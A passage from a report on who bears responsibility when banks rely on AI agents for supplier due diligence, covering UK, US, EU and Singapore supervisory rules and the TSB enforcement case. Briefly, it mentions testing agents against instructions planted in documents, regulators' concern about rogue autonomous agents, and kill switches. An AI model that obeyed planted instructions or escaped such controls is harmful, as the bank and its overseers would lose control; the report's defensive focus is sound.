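An organisation under pressure to hold someone responsible may blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

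In a bank, the person most likely to be blamed unfairly is a manager who approves nine small purchases a week based on summaries. If one goes wrong, the file will name the manager who approved it, but not the people who set the workload and left out the source pages. Disciplining the manager would satisfy those who want someone to blame, but it wouldn't keep the next manager from making the same mistake.

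The chief operating officer has less claim to this defence, because an executive who can insist on seeing the certificate, delay the award or demand a different process has real control, even if it is hard to use on a busy afternoon. Whether the approval was a real check therefore affects who is to blame as well as whether errors are caught. Before punishing anyone, the bank should establish what that person could have done with the time, evidence and authority available.

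### The UK's named executives

To deal with finger-pointing, British law makes each bank decide in advance which executive is responsible for each key area of its business. This system, the Senior Managers Regime, took effect for banks in March 2016. As Mills explains, the bank applies for approval of these appointments and sets out each executive's duties in a Statement of Responsibilities. The FCA enforces the regime together with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety and soundness.

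Section 66 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the PRA fine individuals for misconduct. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, either the PRA or the FCA can act against a senior manager who failed to take the steps the regulator could reasonably expect to prevent or stop a breach of the rules. Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2 similarly requires senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to ensure their part of the business complies with regulation.

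The rule avoids both extremes of the philosophical argument by judging executives on what they did before the error. They can be responsible for a particular error they didn't foresee, but they aren't automatically guilty because one happened.

### TSB's move to a new computer system

The first enforcement decision for failing to take reasonable steps came in April 2023 and concerned Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, according to Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* (2023). Abarca relied too heavily on a supplier's assurance, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), though the case did not involve an AI agent.

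TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to rent Lloyds' computer systems. When the Spanish bank Sabadell made a takeover bid for TSB in 2015, it planned to save money by moving TSB to Sabadell's own platform. In December 2015, TSB decided to have a British version of that platform built. Two of Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would design, build, test and run it. Abarca, who had been chief executive of the Spanish subsidiary before joining TSB in October 2015, became responsible for TSB's relationship with SABIS.

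SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them. In an October 2017 report, the chief risk officer warned the board that TSB still didn't understand its exposure to the services SABIS would provide, including the work of those suppliers.

TSB had planned to switch systems in November 2017 but wasn't ready, and Abarca played a key part in postponing the move. The new plan soon fell behind schedule too. The few services that TSB had moved early, including its mobile app and cash machines, kept having problems. A report by Abarca and other executives traced some of these to defects that testing had missed. TSB did not formally reassess whether SABIS could deliver the rest.

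On 5 April 2018, SABIS replied to Abarca about a request for assurance on the platform. Some tests remained, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. It had written confirmations from three of the four suppliers it considered critical and expected the fourth soon. The fourth arrived on 10 April, as the board was meeting to decide whether to give up its fallback, a copy of the Lloyds system. All but one of these assurances came with unfinished tasks or tests.

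Abarca did not ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had critically examined its suppliers' confirmations. On 17 April, he attested that SABIS was prepared, adding, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." His attestation was one paragraph in a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. SABIS's letter was in an online data room but not in the board's papers.

TSB switched systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. Going back to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB didn't fully resolve it until December.

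The PRA concluded that Abarca had breached Conduct Rule 2. It set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it to £81,620 because he settled early. It made no finding that he had acted deliberately, recklessly or dishonestly. TSB itself paid a £48.65 million fine and £32.7 million in redress to customers, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Together, those two sums were about a thousand times Abarca's fine.

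Abarca didn't write the faulty code, but he doesn't fit Elish's description of someone with little control. He managed the relationship with SABIS, had already helped postpone the move once, and could have asked for a second letter. It is harder to say how much blame the board deserved for accepting a single paragraph.

### Reasonable steps with an agent's report

The PRA judged Abarca's conduct against the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position, given the scale and risk of the project. It did not expect him to guarantee that the new system would work. It also stressed that a good contract isn't enough if the bank doesn't oversee the work, and that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

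The table lists steps for an executive who relies on an agent's due diligence report. The steps are inferred from the PRA's specific criticisms in the TSB case and are not PRA rules for AI agents.

| Criticism in the TSB case | Inferred step for the purchase from B |
|---|---|
| Abarca relied on statements that were partly expectations as if they were facts | Separate what the agent read in a document from what B only promised in its bid |
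| He obtained no further formal assurance about the unfinished tests | Settle every gap that the report mentions before signing |
| He didn't verify whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' confirmations | Find out whether anyone besides the agent has opened the decisive documents |
| He didn't ensure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems | Have the agent retested when reviews of its work find errors |
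| He gave the board his conclusion without SABIS's letter | Put the certificate in the file beside the word "valid" |

By this standard, the chief operating officer is in some ways better placed than Abarca was. The agent reported that the certificate was currently valid and listed no unfinished checks, and the officer had no warning about B. But the agent can't be answerable for anything, whereas SABIS, a company, had signed a letter and was answerable under its contract for its suppliers' work. The agent's report is therefore a weaker assurance, and the officer had more reason to look further.

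The result probably depends on what the officer knew about the process. If the bank had tested the agent and a security specialist had vouched for the certificate, an officer who relied on them would probably have acted reasonably, even though the date was wrong. If the officer knew that nobody had opened B's documents, signing a $9 million contract for sanctions screening would look much more like what Abarca did. An order for printer paper would need far less checking.

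The chief information officer may be at greater risk. Suppose reviewers rechecked 50 of the agent's files in the spring and found several misread dates, but the officer left the agent unchanged. This would resemble TSB's failure to reassess SABIS after the early services went wrong. Either executive would also need records made at the time to prove which steps they took.

Choosing the second-best supplier doesn't by itself break a banking rule. The regulators would have a stronger case if the bank had supervised an important supplier badly, or if its screening had let through illegal payments. They might also set a different standard next time. Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what was reasonable.

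### What the UK authorities have said about AI

The FCA has been clear that the regime covers agents but less clear about how much checking is enough. In December 2025, FCA official Jessica Rusu said the regulator would apply the regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on the accountability and assurance it expects from senior managers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

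Mills addressed this question in July. The review found that no firm wanted to change the regime's basic model, but many were working out how to comply with it as automation increased. Mills expects the regime to work well while AI assists people or makes recommendations, although managers may need to challenge those recommendations effectively. Oversight gets harder when AI prepares actions for a person to authorise. The regime is under the most strain when AI acts within set limits while a person monitors it, because the manager may struggle to show meaningful control. The review recommends that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps.

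Officially, the hypothetical bank's agent only makes recommendations, so Mills would expect the regime to handle it, as long as the chief operating officer has the time and documents to challenge those recommendations.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a report by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes them as help with applying the existing rules. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued that they shed little light on what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). On 24 November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder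 that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers.

The regime is changing only gradually. According to the FCA, reforms that took effect in April 2026 include further guidance on when the senior role that Abarca held applies. That role covers the most senior executive responsible for an area of the business who holds no other senior management function. In its *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response*, the government promises more flexibility while keeping strong standards of accountability.

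The regime has no separate role for AI, so a bank has to decide which executive is responsible for the agent. At the invented bank, the chief information officer and the head of procurement might each assume that the other is responsible, because the agent is both a purchasing tool and software. The bank should put its decision in writing before the agent scores its first bid.

### Who pays for the loss

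Fining an executive doesn't recover the bank's money. Suppose B's software fails after a year, and the bank spends $4 million replacing it and rechecking old payments. The agent's vendor charges $200,000 a year. Software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at about a year's fees and exclude indirect losses. With that cap, the bank would recover at most 5% of its loss, and only if it could show that the vendor was at fault. It could negotiate a higher cap, but a vendor earning $200,000 a year is unlikely to accept liability for $9 million decisions. The bank usually can't claim against the model developer either, because its contract is with the vendor, just as TSB's was with SABIS.

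Supplier B sent a genuine certificate with the correct expiry date on it, which weakens any claim the bank might make against B. The claim would be stronger if the bank's lawyers had made B promise in the contract to keep a current certificate. Such a clause might also have exposed the mistake, since B would have had to check its own certificate before signing.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's loss. AI vendors commonly offer one against claims that their product's output infringes copyright, but this does not help a bank that has chosen the wrong supplier. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports the FCA's concern that firms may depend too much on these vendors. The usual contract terms give banks a financial reason to share that concern.

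Insurance may not cover the loss. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses connected with AI from business policies, and coverage depends on the wording. If a policy excludes any loss arising from the use of AI, the insurer could refuse to pay for the choice of B even though a person approved it. The same policy might have covered a clerk who misread the same date. The bank should read its policies before it gives the clerk's work to an agent. The FCA's rules also forbid firms to insure anyone against FCA fines, so an executive can't pass a fine on to an insurer.

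## What supervisors require of the purchase

Bank supervisors set out how banks should choose and oversee suppliers long before AI agents could read bids. Their texts apply to the bank, not to whoever does the work, so the bank is responsible for the same checks on a supplier whether it assigns them to a compliance officer, a consultant or an AI agent. The American, European and British texts make no exception when software makes the choice.

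The EU's rules are binding law, US supervisors give advice on how to meet wider legal duties, and the UK has a mixture of the two. If an agent misread a supplier's certificate, the consequences would therefore differ between the three.

### The American guidance, stage by stage

The main American text is the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it that June. The guidance does not have the force of law, but in it the agencies remind banks that using a third party doesn't reduce their duty to operate safely and obey the law, including the law on financial crime. American sanctions law can make a bank liable for an illegal payment that it didn't know about, so blaming B or the agent would not be much of a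 defence.

The guidance covers every stage of a supplier relationship: planning, due diligence and selection, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. Banks should take more care over critical activities, such as those that could expose the bank to significant risk if the supplier failed to meet expectations, and sanctions screening is almost certainly a critical activity.

When planning a purchase, the bank considers why it wants an outside firm, what the arrangement will cost, whether its own staff can oversee the supplier, and who would do the work if the arrangement ended. If the activity is critical, managers may take the plan to the board. An agent can estimate the costs, but managers have to decide whether the bank should depend on another firm to meet a legal duty.

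The agencies list 14 subjects for due diligence, including finances, ownership, insurance and subcontractors. If a supplier has a certificate from an independent body, the bank may consider whether the certificate's scope and results are relevant to the service. The agencies don't mention expiry dates there, but B's certificate lapsed two months before the bids closed, so it is weak evidence of B's current security.

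Other parts of the guidance also fit the agent well. The agencies don't accept past experience with a supplier as a substitute for due diligence on a new activity. The department that bought from B in the autumn because its agent found B in the supplier register would have made this mistake. The agencies also consider it important to involve staff with the necessary knowledge and skills at every stage. The invented bank would struggle to show that it had done this after taking its information-security officer out of the evaluation.

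When a bank gets outside help with due diligence, for example from an industry consortium, the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC expect it to evaluate the helper's capabilities and the risks of relying on its work. A rented agent provides similar help, although the guidance doesn't make the comparison. If the comparison holds, the bank should have tested how accurately the agent reads certificates before using its report on B.

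The bank seeks a contract with performance measures, audit rights, limits on subcontracting and a right to terminate. An agent can check a draft for missing clauses, while lawyers decide which ones to give up for a lower price. The bank then monitors B for as long as the contract runs. It also plans what to do if the contract is terminated, which could mean moving the service to another supplier, bringing it in-house or stopping the activity. Stopping isn't an option here, because the bank has to screen payments for as long as it makes them.

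The wrong date alone would probably not break an American rule. An examiner would more likely treat it as a sign of weak risk management and ask why nobody who understood security had opened the page. The consequences would be much worse if B's software then let illegal payments through.

### The proposed American replacement

On 11 September 2026, the same three agencies and the credit union supervisor proposed guidance to replace the 2023 text. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the four agencies have extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December and will rescind the 2023 guidance only when the new guidance is final. The 2023 guidance therefore still applies in early December 2026.

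The proposed guidance omits the lists of factors to consider in contracts and monitoring, and would let banks leave low-risk suppliers out of their inventories, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Examiners would consider a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, and departing from the guidance would not by itself justify supervisory action. Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities.

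It is unclear how much deference a bank would deserve if an agent had made the judgement. If the agent rated B as low-risk and a manager accepted the rating without reading the reasons, an examiner could fairly doubt that the bank had exercised any judgement.

The proposal would also replace the category of critical activities with "higher-risk" relationships. Morrison Foerster describes these as relationships whose disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or would have a material likelihood of doing material harm to the bank's finances. B would qualify, because an interruption in screening could let illegal payments through. The agent's vendor might not, because the bank's purchases would merely be late if the agent stopped working. The greater danger is that the agent keeps working and gets dates wrong, which isn't a disruption in the ordinary sense. The 2023 guidance covers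 this danger better because it includes the consequences of a supplier failing to meet expectations.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT) services, so it would apply to screening software that B hosts but not to office cleaning. Its Articles 28 to 30 deal with suppliers.

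Under Article 28, a bank that uses an ICT supplier remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. Before signing a contract, it must determine whether the service supports a "critical or important" function, assess the risks, carry out due diligence on the supplier and check for conflicts of interest. A function can qualify as critical or important if either an outage or defective performance would materially impair the bank's compliance with financial services law. The bank would be wise to put sanctions screening in this category.

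Article 28 also allows banks to contract only with ICT suppliers that meet appropriate information-security standards. For critical or important functions, a bank must consider before signing whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. B's certificate therefore matters for legal compliance as well as for 10 points in the scoring. B may still meet the standard, since firms sometimes renew late, but the bank signed without current evidence. An EU supervisor could conclude that the bank had failed to do a legally required check, even if the screening software worked perfectly.

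Article 29 also requires the bank to assess concentration risk. The bank must consider whether B would be hard to replace, whether it already has several important contracts with B or closely connected firms, and whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service hard to monitor. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives. An agent can count the existing contracts quickly. But the assessment covers only one bank's dependence, so 20 banks could each pass it and all choose B.

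Every bank must keep a register of information on its ICT contracts and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. The European authorities use these registers to identify suppliers on which the financial system depends. An agent can fill in the register, but any mistakes it makes will mislead the supervisor as well as the bank.

Article 30 requires every ICT contract to include a description of the service, the places where the supplier will store and process data, service levels, help with incidents, termination rights and a way for the bank to recover its data if the supplier fails. Contracts for critical or important functions must also provide for precise performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, tested contingency plans, rights of inspection and audit, and a transition period when the contract ends.

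An agent can compare a contract with this list more reliably than a tired lawyer can. It can't determine how long the transition should last, which depends on how quickly the bank could install C's software instead. DORA also makes the bank's management body, in practice usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing ICT risk. The board must approve the policy on using ICT suppliers, but not every contract.

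The EU's banking regulator has issued guidelines to help large banks prepare for an outage at an important IT provider or the loss of a critical service (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

### The UK's expectations

The PRA's supervisory statement on outsourcing and third-party risk, SS2/21, explains how it expects banks to comply with binding rules in its rulebook. The statement took effect in March 2022. Outsourcing means having another firm do something the bank would otherwise do itself. B's service might count as outsourcing or as an ordinary software purchase, but the PRA expects controls on other arrangements to be as robust as those on outsourcing when they carry the same risk.

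A bank must notify the PRA before entering into a material outsourcing arrangement. The PRA also expects due diligence, a written agreement with audit and access rights, and an exit plan that would work if the supplier suddenly collapsed. The board approves the outsourcing policy. Regulators fined TSB over its failed move to a new computer system, and the failings included poor management of outsourcing risk.

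In its statement, the PRA says that for material outsourcing, a bank should assess whether the information in a supplier's certificate is adequate, and should not assume that having the certificate is enough. An agent that reduces the certificate's dates and scope to the word "valid" encourages that assumption. If the bank had mentioned B's certificate in its notification to the PRA, it would also have to correct the notification.

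In December 2024, the PRA and the FCA proposed extending their reporting and register requirements from outsourcing to other material supplier arrangements. A bank signing a three-year contract should check when the changes apply to it. Since January 2025, the authorities have had powers to oversee suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. These powers don't relieve banks of their own duties.

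### Which of these duties an agent can perform

None of these texts divides the work between people and agents. The table is an inference from the duties they contain.

| Duty | In the sanctions purchase | The agent's part | The people's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to use a supplier | Should an outside firm screen payments? | Prepares cost estimates | Management decides, with the board for critical activities |
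| Classify the service | Is screening critical, important or material? | Prepares a draft | The risk team proposes and management approves |
| Gather facts | Owners, accounts, sanctions searches, certificate dates | Performs | A specialist rereads the facts that decide the result |
| Accept or refuse gaps | Can the bank choose B without a current certificate? | Prepares a list of gaps | The chief operating officer decides, with specialist advice |
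| Assess concentration | Would B be hard to replace? | Counts contracts, prepares the rest | Management decides |
| Agree the contract | Audit, data, notice and exit terms | Checks for missing clauses | Lawyers negotiate and an authorised person signs |
| Keep the register | B's entry | Performs | The risk team compares it with the documents |
| Monitor | Wrongly held payments, new certificates | Performs | The payments and risk teams decide how to respond |
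| Plan the exit | Moving to C or another firm | Prepares a plan | Staff test it and management decides when to leave |

The agent can do most of the work of finding and comparing facts, because someone else can check the result, but it should not accept a risk on the bank's behalf. If the agent had correctly reported that B's certificate had expired, the chief operating officer could have rejected B, or agreed to proceed only if B renewed the certificate before signing. Because the agent marked the certificate as valid, the bank accepted the risk of an uncertified supplier without anyone deciding to.

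### The agent is also a purchase

The invented bank rents its agent for $200,000 a year from a vendor, which uses another company's language model. That model may run on a third company's servers. The bank therefore has to check the vendor much as it checks B, and find out how well the vendor oversees the companies it depends on. American supervisors ask banks to consider how much a supplier relies on subcontractors and how it selects and controls them.

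The bank should base its due diligence on the decisions the agent will influence rather than on the agent's price, which can make the purchase seem minor. A two-year contract for the agent costs $400,000, so a department head with a $500,000 approval limit could sign it without asking the chief operating officer. The agent would then evaluate contracts worth many times that amount.

People should do that due diligence, because an agent shouldn't evaluate the company that supplies it. It probably shouldn't score bids from that company's competitors either.

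Pinsent Masons' *Agentic AI changes supplier due diligence for financial services firms, say experts* gives practical advice on suppliers that use agents. Yvonne Dunn, a lawyer at the firm, thinks how much autonomy an agent has matters more than how it works. The bank should find out whether a person takes part in each decision, only supervises or has no role. Unless a person takes part in each decision, the bank will probably want automatic stops that disable the agent when its confidence drops or it attempts something outside its limits. A stop based on confidence wouldn't have helped with B if the agent was confident about the wrong year.

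Dunn's colleague Luke Scanlon recommends checking AI security separately, including how well the agent resists instructions planted in documents, whether it records who has accessed the model, and whether it can detect tampering. The vendor should ideally also have a procedure for AI incidents separate from its general IT one. Pinsent Masons' advice also applies to B. If B uses an agent to dismiss possible sanctions matches, the bank needs to know how many the agent dismisses without a person looking.

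Some of what the bank needs from the agent's vendor belongs in the contract.

The bank should have the right to inspect the vendor's controls and test the agent on the bank's own documents. A right to audit the vendor covers the model developer only if the vendor has obtained that right from the developer and can pass it on. A large developer is unlikely to admit auditors from every bank that uses its model. DORA lets the parties agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights, and the PRA accepts audits that several banks share. In practice, the bank will often receive a certificate instead, and will have to check that it hasn't expired.

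**Access to logs.** The bank may need the agent's logs after it stops using the agent. If the bank drops the vendor after a year, its contract with B still has two years to run. The vendor should therefore hand over the logs before the account closes, in a format the bank can read without the vendor's software.

**Notice of model changes.** DORA's requirement for notice of material developments may not be specific enough, because a vendor could regard a newer model as an improvement that needs no warning. The contract could require 30 days' notice of any change to the model or its standing instructions, and let the bank run old purchases through both versions before switching. But the vendor depends on the developer's terms. If the developer retires models at 60 days' notice, a vendor that promises to keep the old one for a year may be unable to do so.

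**Exit.** The bank can replace the software more easily than the people who used to do the work. If the vendor fails halfway through a purchase, someone still has to read the bids. The bank could run a few purchases a year without the agent to keep its staff in practice and to get results to compare with the agent's.

The bank should also look at the two suppliers together. If B's screening service and the purchasing agent depend on the same cloud provider, one long outage could stop the screening and slow the search for a replacement.

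### Banks that can't negotiate

All of this assumes that the vendor wants the bank's business enough to change its contract. In November 2025, the OCC asked why small banks often lack that bargaining power in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement With Core Service Providers*. Core service providers supply the systems that run a bank's accounts, payments and other basic functions. The request also covers other essential suppliers, including those that provide AI.

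The OCC cites a survey in which the three largest core providers served more than 70% of American deposit-taking institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. Small banks told the agency about fees to access their own data, non-disclosure agreements that hide prices and contract terms, bundles of services they didn't need, and high costs of leaving. They also complained of bills so long and confusing that finding the repeated errors took many hours. In a survey by the American Bankers Association, institutions rated their core providers' effectiveness at 2.78 out of 5.

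Several banks praised their providers, and some acknowledged that longer contracts could bring lower prices. The complaints came from comment letters and informal meetings, so they don't show how common each problem is.

The same practices would make an agent harder to supervise. A non-disclosure agreement that covered test results could stop two banks from comparing how often the agent misreads certificates. Data fees could make the agent's logs too expensive to recover. A core provider might also add a purchasing agent to a bundle, so that the bank would acquire it without choosing it. PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026) points out that an exit plan is of little use to a bank that can't afford to leave.

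The OCC asked for views on several remedies: a public database of banks' experiences with suppliers, a registry of contract terms, certification of fair contracts, and access to supervisors' examination reports before a bank signs. The registry would help most when a bank buys the agent, because a small bank could see whether a vendor had already agreed to notify another customer of model changes. The law firm Covington notes that a 1962 law already lets American supervisors examine certain services as if the bank performed them itself, but it expects debate about whether the OCC has the power to pursue its other ideas.

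In September 2026, supervisors proposed the new guidance and, on the same day, issued a joint statement on supervising certain services that core providers supply to community banks. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) list the two separately. Supervisors are concerned that some providers disclose little and can disrupt banks' due diligence, according to Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026). The FDIC is also working with trade groups on an independent body that would help certify whether suppliers meet federal guidelines, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026).

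Certification could save hundreds of small banks from sending the same questionnaire to the same vendor. It would be less useful for predicting how an agent will perform on a particular bank's scanned documents, and it could become outdated when the vendor changes the model. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that some community bank executives want regulatory standards that account for the added risk from AI suppliers.

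A small bank can give the agent less authority without the vendor's consent. If the vendor refuses to provide logs or warn of model changes, the bank can limit the agent to compiling a table of facts and have an employee open the certificates of the top two bidders. That might take an hour for each large purchase, probably less time than the bank would spend trying to renegotiate the contract.

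## What supervisors expect of the agent itself

Third-party rules cover how a bank should choose the agent's vendor and what to put in the contract, but they offer little guidance on testing a system that scores bids or deciding how far to trust it. American banks have had such guidance for statistical models since 2011, so a bank might send its new purchasing agent to the team that validates those models. But the current US guidance leaves agents out. Singapore's supervisor has included agents by name, while the British, Canadian and EU texts cover some of them through broad definitions.

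### What counts as a model in the United States

Model risk management is how banks test, document and monitor the quantitative models they rely on. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, for example, the bank lends too much. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject with a shorter text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 26-2.

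The agencies define a model as a complex method that uses theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories.

This definition is easy to apply to parts of the sanctions purchase. The program that adds up B's points does arithmetic, so it isn't a model, and neither is the rule that compares an expiry date with 30 June. A statistical tool that estimates B's chance of going bankrupt within three years clearly is a model.

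The agent fits the definition of a model badly. It gives B a score of 82, but the score doesn't estimate anything the bank could later measure. A bank can compare a default model's predictions with which suppliers go bankrupt, but no future event will show that B deserved 82 points. The language model inside the agent is statistical, but the 10 points for a certificate come from the buyer's criteria and not from any theory about suppliers. The agent also decides which documents to open and writes a recommendation, which no default model does.

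The agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the scope of the guidance in its third footnote, calling both "novel and rapidly evolving." In the same footnote, they tell banks to use their own risk management and governance practices to determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. Other AI, such as a conventional machine-learning model that flags fraud, stays within scope.

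Oddly, the guidance would have the bank validate the bankruptcy model that supplies one line of the due-diligence file, but not the agent that decides how much that line matters. B's screening software may also count as a model if it matches names statistically, in which case the guidance would cover the software but not the agent that chose it.

The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The Federal Reserve and the other two agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not complying with it, though they can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. If the invented bank has $20 billion, the agencies would generally leave even its ordinary models to its own judgement, unless it used unusually many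 or complex ones. Banks therefore lack a shared description of good practice for agents, rather than a rule that would have protected them.

### Borrowing the guidance anyway

Nothing stops a bank from applying the same principles to its agent, and several of them carry over well.

The agencies judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. They generally consider models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements riskier than others. By that reasoning, the same agent is much more important when it chooses a sanctions-screening firm than when it chooses a printer paper supplier, so the bank would have to rate each use separately.

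Supervisors also warn that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk. Turning a model of mortgage defaults into a model of credit card defaults takes some work, but a procurement manager can extend an agent to contract renewals, or to choosing a law firm, by typing one sentence. The bank therefore needs a written list of permitted uses, and someone who checks the agent's work against it.

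The agencies use "effective challenge" to mean critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, the independence to be objective and the standing in the bank to get changes made. The vendor's engineers have the expertise but are not independent. The information-security officer has both expertise and independence on certificates, but may lack the standing to delay an agent that the chief information officer has already announced.

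Validation is harder to apply to the agent. Part of validation is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened. A bank with 100,000 loans can compare predicted defaults with real ones every quarter. The invented bank makes only 40 large purchases a year, waits up to three years to see how each supplier performs, and never finds out how supplier C would have done. Comparing the agent's choices with their results would take many years to yield anything useful.

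But the bank can test the facts behind those choices. The agent reads 2,000 bids a year, four for each of 500 purchases, and each bid contains dates and prices that a person can look up. A reviewer who checked one certificate date in each of 300 bids would get a decent estimate of how often the agent misreads them. For judgements that no document can settle, such as how many points a support plan deserves, the agencies' suggestion of benchmarking is useful. They mention comparing one model with another, and the bank could also compare the agent's marks with those of its human evaluators.

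The agencies acknowledge that a vendor might not hand over its code, data or methods, but they still expect banks to understand the design, development data and performance of a vendor's model. Banks can realistically do this when the vendor sells a credit score. But a vendor that built its purchasing agent on another company's language model probably doesn't know what data that company used, so it can't tell the bank.

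Validation normally comes before first use. When a bank can't wait, the agencies suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The invented bank could follow this advice by restricting the agent to small purchases for six months before letting it handle a $9 million one.

### What American examiners ask

Without waiting for guidance on agents, the OCC and the Federal Reserve have begun asking banks in routine examinations to map how they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, customer identity checks and sanctions screening, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from June. Three people familiar with the matter said examiners asked detailed questions about vendors, client data, human oversight, subcontractors, plans for failures and "kill switches", controls that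 shut a system down at once. One said AI comes up in every bank examination. The regulators were not yet prescribing answers.

Choosing suppliers isn't among the areas Reuters names. A bank that mapped its AI in sanctions screening would list any AI inside B's software but could easily omit the agent that picked B. Including every system that influences who does the screening would be safer, because an examiner who later finds the wrong date will also notice that the agent was missing from the map.

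A kill switch would help in some of the cases described earlier. If the agent was splitting a large purchase into monthly orders, an employee who noticed in April could stop it before the May order. The switch would not have helped with B's certificate, because the agent had finished its work and nobody knew that anything was wrong. Stopping a purchasing agent also leaves purchases unfinished. The agent might have scored two of four bids, or promised one bidder an extension that the others don't know about. The bank needs a list of purchases in progress and staff who can take them over, which is presumably what examiners are checking when they ask about plans for failures.

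*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three top American regulators were asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Regulators were mainly worried that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine financial stability. That has little to do with scoring bids, but a bank that rents a purchasing agent may not know whether its vendor built it on a Chinese model, and would have to find out before it could answer the American regulators.

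These accounts come from unnamed people describing private conversations, so they show which subjects interest examiners but not which answers satisfy them.

In April, the OCC said that the three agencies would issue a formal public request for information about how banks use AI, including agents. The request was still only a plan in mid-June, and there is no clear sign that the agencies have issued it since. It will impose no duties, because such a request only collects comments before regulators decide whether to act.

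State supervisors have moved faster than federal ones. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI. Most state-chartered banks also answer to a federal supervisor. If the invented bank had a state charter, a state examiner might assign its agent to a risk tier while a federal examiner worked from guidance that leaves agents out.

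### Singapore's guidelines

By contrast, the Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management that MAS issued on 7 October 2026 apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation worldwide.

Banks should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines from 7 October 2027 and Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). Sections 3 and 4 cover oversight and the systems for managing AI risk, while Sections 5 and 6 cover controls over an AI system's life cycle, from development to retirement, and the staff and skills a bank needs. MAS had proposed a 12-month transition in its draft of November 2025, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence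 Risk Management* (2025), so banks have gained a year to meet Sections 5 and 6, which probably require more work.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations. In proportion to the risk, institutions should oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout the AI life cycle, and manage the risks of third parties' AI. Oversight starts with the board and senior management, who set the institution's policies and its appetite for AI risk.

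The draft, which had the same four parts as the final version, shows what this might involve for a purchasing agent.

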